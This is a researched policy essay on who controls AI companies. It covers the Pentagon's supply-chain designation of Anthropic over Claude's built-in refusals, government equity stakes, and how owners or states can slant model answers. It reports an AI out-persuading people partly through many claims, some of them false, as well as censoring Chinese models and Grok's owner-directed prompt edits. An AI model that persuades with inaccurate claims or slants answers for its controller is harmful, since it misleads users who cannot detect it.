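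The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a similar law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Small differences in wording between the two laws turned out to matter.

| | 10 USC 3252 | FASCSA (41 USC 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | A person, who need not be hostile according to the D.C. Circuit |
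| What the person might do | Sabotage the system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

### Two courts, two answers

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude, and that "these measures appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision a disgrace.

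Lin went further in her final judgment in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation under section 3252 broke that law. The government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model it had delivered or shut one down. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The record did not describe any less intrusive measures that officials had considered. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

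The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against letting judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. In September it upheld the designation 2–1.

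Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. He therefore thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not from its public statements. The majority also excused the lack of warning on grounds of urgency, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

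Katsas was right that a company that cannot alter a model after delivery can still train the next one to refuse. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it for use, so they have a chance to catch such a change. The examples of refusal are also weaker evidence than they seem. The one the government cited most often in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

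The larger difficulty is that every developer trains its models and could train them to refuse something. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant FASCSA for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that advises contractors, asks whether a cloud company could become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off an agency that hadn't paid its bills. That result would follow fairly directly from treating the power to withhold a service as the risk.

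On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions rarely succeed, though a dissent and a conflicting decision in California improve this one's chances.

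In the meantime, Anthropic's victory in California does not help contractors much. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding. They may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and remove it if the Pentagon tells them to. It is uncertain how far this extends to a contractor's general office work.

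### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute says a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's red lines. He argued that a commander under missile attack could not wait for someone in San Francisco to answer the phone.

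Anthropic denied wanting any role in military operations. Amodei said its exceptions covered broad areas of use and that military decisions belonged to the military. He thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated AI, which could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence, apart from Michael's account of the December meeting, that Anthropic had asked for any operational role beyond its usage policy.

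"Veto" is a strong word for a refusal by one of several suppliers, and by Hegseth's own account he had many others to choose from. The word fits better when the armed forces depend on a model they cannot quickly replace, and Hegseth did allow up to six months to replace Claude. Such dependence is a good reason for the Pentagon to use more than one supplier, but not a reason for the government to punish a supplier that offers to leave.

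Anthropic's case for its exception on domestic surveillance is stronger than its case for the one on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can test whether an autonomous weapon is reliable, and has good reason to, because a faulty one could kill its own troops. A limit on domestic surveillance, however, restrains the government itself. A requirement that surveillance be lawful also protects people less than it seems to, because the executive branch is the first to judge what is lawful, and a secret programme may never come before a court. If every supplier had to accept any lawful use, as Hegseth's January order requires, none could refuse to help with such a programme.

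It is hard to tell how much pressure the designation put on Anthropic. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA. Yet its revenue grew quickly in the first half of 2026, and it was still fighting the designation in October. The government also wanted Anthropic's technology, and in April White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company on Mythos. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA, so the courts have not had to decide whether a president can force a developer to remove a restriction.

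### Shares instead of orders

A government can avoid most of these legal problems by buying shares from a willing company. The Takings Clause doesn't apply because a voluntary sale isn't a seizure. What the government gains depends more on the terms of the deal than on its size.

| Arrangement | Size | Votes | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's plan | 50% of AI companies, worth $426 billion in OpenAI's case | Half, if the shares carry ordinary votes | Could block anything that needs a majority |
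| OpenAI's reported offer | 5%, worth about $42.6 billion | None reported | None reported |
| Intel | 9.9%, bought for $8.9 billion | With Intel's board, with limited exceptions | None |
| U.S. Steel | One "golden share" with no claim on profits | One seat on the board | Several named decisions, including plant closures |

Both AI proposals use OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and neither has gone into effect. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan is ten times as large as OpenAI's offer and might also differ in kind, because it would give the government half the votes. The government could not pass a resolution alone, but it would need only a few other shareholders to agree. The plan could also weaken owners who now have control. Anthropic's founders, for example, are to direct 50.1 per cent of the vote on key matters, but their share would fall to about 25 per cent if the government received new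 shares with as many votes as all the existing ones. Non-voting shares would give the public the same money and leave the founders in charge. If Congress imposed the plan without paying for the shares, the owners would probably challenge it under the Takings Clause, and the government might defend it as a tax that companies pay in stock.

Altman's idea was much smaller. In July 2026 it emerged that he had discussed offering the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, he suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund so that the public could share in their growth. OpenAI might also gain politically, because a government that owned part of it would have a reason to want it to do well.

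The Intel deal is the closest thing to a precedent. In August 2025, days after Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, the company agreed to sell the government the stake. The government paid with money it had already promised Intel, $5.7 billion from the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus*.

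This made the government Intel's largest shareholder. But it has no board seat, no say in governance and no special right to information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The deal has gone very well financially so far. The government's shares peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint. An AI company's shares could rise as fast, or lose most of their value if Schneier and Sanders are right about the industry.

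The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government important control rights without meaningful ownership. The government received it in June 2025, when it let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The share lets the president veto moving the headquarters or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, and closing certain plants, a power the administration has already used in Illinois. A similar share in an AI company could include a veto over moving model weights abroad or releasing a new model. That could bring the government closer to nationalization than its 9.9 per cent stake in Intel has.

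### When the regulator is a shareholder

By early December 2026, the federal government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported by CBS News. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint put the total at 43 deals, including warrants that the government can exchange for shares later. The totals differ partly because one counts companies and the other counts deals. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the government has spent around $30 billion. Fourteen of the deals are in semiconductors, at least 16 in metals and other natural resources, and nine in quantum computing. None of the companies named in either article is a leading developer of frontier models.

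Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, but owning a stake in companies it regulates and buys from gives it a reason to favour them over their competitors. He also complains that the administration made its investments without Congress's approval. Earlier governments usually bought shares during a war or crisis and with legislators' consent, as in the 2008 bank rescues. Analysts told the Journal that the legal authority for some of the new deals was untested.

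A government that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest when it regulates that company. Suppose officials were deciding whether to block a dangerous OpenAI model, and blocking it would cut the company's value by a tenth, or about $85 billion. A government that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion, and one that owned half would lose $42.6 billion. Either government might still block the model, but doing so would go against its financial interest.

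Supporters of public stakes, such as Kalash, reply that non-voting shares in a separate public fund can spread the gains from AI without giving officials control. This answers the fear that a president might use the votes to run the company. It is a weaker answer to DeHaven's objection, because officials without votes can still want the share price to rise. Even if the fund's managers were independent, the treasury would lose money when a regulator was strict.

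Holding equal stakes in several developers, as Altman suggested, would reduce the government's temptation to favour one of them. It would still have a reason to favour the whole group over smaller companies and makers of open-weight models, or to delay rules that would hurt the whole group. Keeping the stakes small would limit the money involved. A government that wants a share of the profits could instead tax them. This would create a weaker version of the same conflict, but the government's income would not depend on how particular firms perform.

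### Nvidia

On 1 December 2026, Semafor reported that Trump was considering a government stake in Nvidia. He had raised the idea privately but not with the company, and nobody has reported the size or terms of a deal. On 23 November he had told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". His worry about insider trading seems well founded, since the government knows before other investors whether it will let Nvidia sell a chip abroad.

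The US government already makes money when it lets Nvidia sell certain AI chips to China. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that receive permission for such sales must give the government part of the proceeds, which Mint puts at an estimated 15 to 20 per cent. A government stake in Nvidia would give it more to gain from approving those sales, even when officials had security reasons to refuse. The stake could also affect AI developers that the government doesn't own, because most need Nvidia's chips and there are rarely enough for everyone. If officials could influence who received chips first, they might slow one developer and help another without ordering either to do anything.

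The president also has a personal interest. A Washington Post analysis put his Nvidia shares at between $6 million and $71 million in September, IBTimes UK reports. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. A public fund run by independent managers would not remove this conflict, because the president owns these shares himself.

Trump had just helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, although the government owned no shares in the company. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that Trump had called him twice after he resigned, to ask about Huang's family. He said he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for his help, and that he had not known about Trump's Nvidia holdings, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). DeHaven expects Democrats to investigate the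 government's stakes when they take control of Congress in January.

Copying the Intel deal with Nvidia would be difficult. The government paid for its Intel shares largely by converting subsidies, and The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia has received no equivalent funding to convert. The government would have to find the money elsewhere or offer Nvidia something else, most obviously permission to sell more chips to China. That offer would also be the most likely to compromise the government as a regulator.

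## What happens to information and expression under government or private control?

A government could influence what an AI company's models tell people if it owns part of the company, buys its products or approves its releases. A private owner could do the same, perhaps with a single instruction to an engineer. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and most have no way of knowing why they got a particular answer.

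### Where a controller can change an answer

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. If the developer leaves out some documents or includes many copies of others, the model will repeat different claims and phrases. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of good and bad answers, which teaches it when to refuse and how to describe a disputed subject. Once the model is in use, the company adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and is normally hidden from users. A separate filter, like the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5, may block a question or an answer. Many assistants also search the web before they reply, so the operator can influence an answer by choosing which sources come first.

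These methods differ in how much effort they take and how long they last. Changing the training data usually means training a new model, which takes months, but one employee can edit a system prompt in a few minutes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model still gets whatever the developer trained into it, but not the company's system prompt or filters.

Developers routinely remove spam from training data, teach models not to help with poisons, and use the system prompt to tell a model the date. A filter therefore doesn't prove political censorship, and outsiders have to compare a model's answers to find out whether someone is slanting them.

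### The record of questions

An assistant also collects information about its users. Its operator can store every question with the account of the person who asked it, whereas the publisher of a printed book doesn't know which pages a reader returns to. People ask about their illnesses and debts, or whether a protest is legal, and some will not ask if they suspect that an official might read the question. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by more than 20 per cent after Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in June 2013, even though reading the articles remained legal.

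The US government is building its own assistant, America.gov, which Trump ordered on 29 September 2026. People will sign in, ask questions in plain language and complete some transactions with federal agencies. Under the order, agencies will keep control of their own records and the site is not intended to create a central federal system of records about individuals, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. A president can change an executive order at any time, but a site for benefits and permits is a fairly minor risk. By contrast, if the government nationalized ChatGPT, it would hold the questions of around a billion people.

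Private ownership protects these records less than users may assume. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted several months. Police can also get chats with a warrant. The advantage of a private operator is that the state has to ask for the records, and the company can object.

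### An assistant that argues back

Censorship through an AI model is harder to detect than a book ban. Readers know that a banned book exists, and a copy from abroad shows them what the censor wanted to hide. An AI model writes a new answer for each person in a private conversation, so there is no published edition to compare. It can leave out an event, describe it falsely, or answer the reader's objections one at a time. It may also summarize the news for that reader and draft their letters.

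*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive such a system can be, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, and the best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

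| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours | 8.3 |
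| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Practised against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructed to persuade by providing information | About 12.9 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false. This suggests that a government or company controlling such an AI might be able to mislead people without raising much suspicion.

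In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and his co-authors contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. If a tenth of an electorate had one such conversation, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points by the follow-up. Someone who consults an assistant every day might be influenced more, but it is uncertain how far the effects of repeated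 conversations add up. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, which isn't how most people encounter political argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns could use equally good AI, its supplier could tilt the contest by choosing which positions its models would argue for. Either a government or a company could do this without sending any campaign messages itself.

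### Thierer, Sacks and the Chinese evidence

In his R Street Institute essay, Thierer argues that public stakes in AI companies would politicize decisions about which answers are acceptable. Officials could then penalize groups and ideas they disliked. His evidence comes from broadcasting, where Federal Communications Commission chair Brendan Carr has threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. Newspapers need no such licence, so Carr has no comparable power over them. A licensing law for frontier models would put AI developers in the same position as broadcasters.

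Thierer also cites Lukianoff's warning about a government monopoly and David Sacks's warning about "Central Government AI". Sacks, addressing conservatives who were considering AI regulation, said such a system would have "even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior". Both warnings are predictions about the United States. Measurements exist for China, but its government already had far more control over speech.

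China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before publicly offering services that could influence public opinion, and the internet regulator audits them afterwards.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, repeating each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

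Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model said the government managed the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were within the American range, so the gap between Chinese and American models was less consistent for false answers than for refusals.

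The Chinese text that these models are trained on has been censored for decades, which might explain the results without any action by the companies. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. The language made some difference, but much less than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, and ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the rules took effect, refused least often among the Chinese models. These results are consistent with companies restricting their models to obey the law, although Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove it. The models are also old, with the DeepSeek version dating from 2025 and the other three Chinese models from 2023.

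If the rules are the cause, Beijing got these results without owning the companies. This supports Thierer's argument about soft nationalization. It also means a country could keep its AI companies private and still lose much of the freedom of expression that private ownership is supposed to protect.

### State media in other countries' models

Chinese propaganda has also reached models that Beijing does not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or had distributed through an official study app. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political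 leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer that removed those sites from its training data would still keep most of the copied text.

The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on some of this material. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model described China as an autocracy, while the retrained one denied this and cited the "people's democracy".

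It is harder to show the same effect in commercial models, because companies do not publish their training data. Nine annotators, judging blind, rated a commercial model's Chinese answer as more favourable than its English one in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries where one language dominates, and models tended to give more favourable answers about a government in the local language if the country's press was less free. Any one of these results could have another explanation, as they acknowledge, but together the results make a fairly strong case. Messing, a co-author, later reran the study's test of whether models have memorized state-media phrases. Current models completed the phrases more often than the older ones had, perhaps because they memorize more text of every kind. A separate study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, found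 evidence of such bias in every model it tested.

Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and the researchers believe the influence has so far been unintentional. But governments now have a reason to influence models deliberately. They can publish unlimited free text while newspapers put their work behind paywalls, and training data contains more of whatever is easy to collect. Nationalizing an American laboratory would not prevent this, since its engineers would collect text from the same internet.

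### The order on "woke AI"

The United States government has begun to set political conditions for the AI models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a July order published in the Federal Register, allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor has not complied, the vendor pays for removing the model.

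The order is milder than its title. It says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and that disclosure would be useful to people of any political view. One of the order's examples describes a real failure. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicized historically inaccurate ones.

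The order specifies in advance which ideas are ideological. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most destructive ideologies, and treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Scholars disagree about both concepts, so one official might accept a model's account of the evidence as truthful and another might reject it as dogma. A future president could keep the same contract terms and use them against different ideas.

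Agencies have started to enforce the order. The White House budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave them until 11 March 2026 to add the requirements to their contracting policies and create a way for staff to report answers that break the rules. The Pentagon issued its own contract language in October. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer. Officials may also ask how the company trained the model and how it moderates content.

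Industry and civil-liberties groups objected to similar terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government. A trade group that represents Microsoft and OpenAI said the terms were unworkable because a language model produces probable answers and can't guarantee accuracy. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined three other groups in asking the GSA to drop the neutrality requirements. The agency had already removed a clause that would have required models to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes".

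The order formally applies only to federal purchases, but a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. Private users would then get the government's preferred answers too. It is unclear whether this has happened. Sacks, who warns about government AI, was Trump's AI adviser when the order was signed, which makes the order an awkward precedent for him.

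### What the First Amendment forbids

The First Amendment restrains the government, including when it acts through a private company. It generally prevents officials from banning opinions or punishing people for expressing them, which is partly why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. The law is less clear about jawboning, in which officials use threats or persuasion, without a formal order, to press a company to restrict speech.

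In a May 2024 report, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee concluded that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their content policies because of pressure from the Biden White House. For instance, Amazon stopped promoting some anti-vaccine books on the day its staff met White House officials in March 2021. The committee's staff wanted to embarrass a Democratic president, but they relied partly on the companies' own emails. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the committee in August 2024 that the pressure had been wrong, though he also said that Meta had made its own decisions. In another report that December, the committee's staff accused the administration of trying to influence AI models in similar ways.

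Two Supreme Court decisions from 2024 show when such pressure is illegal and how hard it is to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop working with it. The NRA alleged that she had offered to go easier on Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if the insurer dropped gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten government action to suppress its speech. To tell the difference, courts consider the official's tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened and whether she mentioned any consequences. An appeals court later dismissed the claims against Vullo, holding that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

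In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users challenged federal officials' requests that platforms remove posts about subjects such as covid-19. The Supreme Court rejected their case 6–3 without deciding whether officials had broken the law. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before officials got involved. The plaintiffs therefore could not show that the government was responsible for particular removals, or that it was likely to cause more.

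An AI user would have even more trouble with such a case, because people can usually tell when their post has disappeared but may never suspect that an answer was softened. The developer would know whether an official had asked for the change, but it might prefer to stay on good terms with the government, as OpenAI seems to have done when Lutnick phoned Altman about GPT-5.6. If the government owned shares, officials could also raise the matter as investors, without saying anything a court would recognize as a threat.

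Hard nationalization would probably give users a new protection against being refused service because of their opinions. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak, a railway company created by Congress with a board mostly appointed by the government. It would probably bind a nationalized OpenAI too. A minority stake like the government's in Intel would not have this effect.

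Users might lose more than they gain from nationalization, though. The government is free to choose its own message when it speaks for itself, so if a court decided that a state-owned model's answers were government speech, the Constitution would not require them to be balanced. Courts have not settled this question or how far the First Amendment protects private models' output.

### Grok and its owner

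A private owner has more legal freedom to slant a model than an official does. Musk's Grok, made by xAI and built into his social network X, is the best-documented case. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without permission. In May, Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often discussed. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, and it began publishing Grok's prompts.

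In July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. The company apologized and said a software change had led Grok to imitate extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions, so he could influence an answer without anyone editing the prompt.

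The same month, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The New York Times, which reported this exchange, tested several versions of Grok on political questions. It found that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, though about a third had moved to the left.

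These episodes show that one owner, or one careless employee, could within a day change what a widely used assistant said. Reporters caught most of these crude changes because Grok's behaviour was bizarre or its prompt leaked. A small change in fine-tuning that made an assistant slightly more favourable to its owner's businesses would be much harder to find.

### Do other models have a political slant?

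Researchers usually find that American models lean left. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, about 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by xAI's, despite Musk's politics. Respondents saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

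Newer models still show political bias. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view.

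Companies report better results from their own tests. According to Fortune, Anthropic has reported that Claude scored 94 per cent on the company's measure of even-handedness. The test compares how well a model handles matching requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against the same policy. A model could do well on that test and still give a left-leaning answer to a direct question, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

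Any measure of slant depends on which questions it includes and what it counts as neutral. Where the evidence favours one side, a model that gives both sides equal space is less accurate. These are reasons to distrust precise rankings of companies and to worry about officials who cancel contracts on the basis of such judgements. Nobody has shown that the general leftward slant was a political decision. It may come from the training text or from the people who rate answers during fine-tuning. Users get the slanted answer either way, but an accidental slant is easier to correct because the company has less reason to defend it.

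### Can users switch?

The usual reply to worries about private bias is that a dissatisfied user can switch to another model. Several companies offer models of similar quality, and a person can ask two of them the same question in a minute. Open-weight models add another remedy, because outsiders can alter them. The Chinese state could regulate DeepSeek, for example, but it could not stop a foreign company from changing a copy of its model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on around 300 subjects censored in China.

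Switching works best against a change that users notice. Grok's worst answers appeared publicly on X, but most conversations with chatbots are private. The participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones, so they might not have known when to leave. Switching also does little about a bias that all the models share. A conservative who leaves ChatGPT because of its slant may find much the same slant in Claude, and a Chinese speaker may encounter phrases from the same state media in both. Some people cannot switch because an employer or school chose their assistant.

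Even so, competitors limit an owner's power. Journalists can compare different models' answers, and a company that refuses to discuss an event looks foolish if its rivals discuss it freely. A centralized project would remove both the alternatives and the chance to compare them. This is the strongest part of Thierer's argument about speech, but it applies equally to a private monopoly. The argument also depends on companies deciding separately. If every large developer sells to Washington on the same contract terms, their models could become more alike even though their owners still compete.

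### The example of public broadcasters

Public ownership does not always give the government editorial control. The BBC is a public corporation whose charter guarantees its independence. It gets most of its money from a household fee, and it has often angered sitting governments. British ministers choose the chair and, in effect, four of the other 13 board members, but they do not edit the news. A publicly owned AI developer could have a similar charter, and some users might find it more trustworthy than a company whose owner intervenes when he dislikes an answer.

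American public broadcasting is a less reassuring example. A 1967 law barred federal officials from controlling its content but did not protect its funding from politicians who disliked that content. In 2025 Trump accused its main networks, NPR and PBS, of bias, and Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already set aside for the corporation that funded public stations. The corporation then closed.

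A public AI developer would be more exposed to this kind of pressure because it would need much more money. The BBC's licence fee raised about £3.8 billion in the year to March 2025, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Few governments would provide that much every year without asking for some influence in return.

The BBC's independence also depends on its staff and its audience. Hundreds of journalists would know if a minister began to dictate the news, and some would resign or tell a newspaper. Everyone gets the same bulletin, so people can complain about a particular sentence. At a state-owned AI laboratory, however, a few engineers could change the system prompt, and each user would see only their own answers.

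## Which safeguards could limit whoever controls advanced AI?

A charter like the BBC's limits the people who run an institution without changing who owns it. Reformers have proposed several ways to place similar limits on whoever controls advanced AI. All except open-weight release rely on someone outside the controller's reach who can find out what the controller is doing and has some power to stop it.

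### Private inspectors with public authority

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to inspect AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. If a developer joined, one of these bodies would check that it met a higher standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers did with its models. The government could authorize several bodies with different methods and prices, and would supervise them all.

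Ball favors regulating companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and a threshold that covers only frontier models today will soon cover smaller firms' models. Inspecting the whole company would also include models it keeps for its own researchers. An intermediary could pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

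The plan mainly restrains executives. It also makes it harder for officials to use a safety review to punish a company, though a president could still threaten to withdraw an inspector's authorization. Developers could also choose a lenient inspector, which is a more obvious weakness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Ball includes safeguards against inspectors competing to be lenient, but these safeguards depend on officials who know enough to check the inspectors' work.

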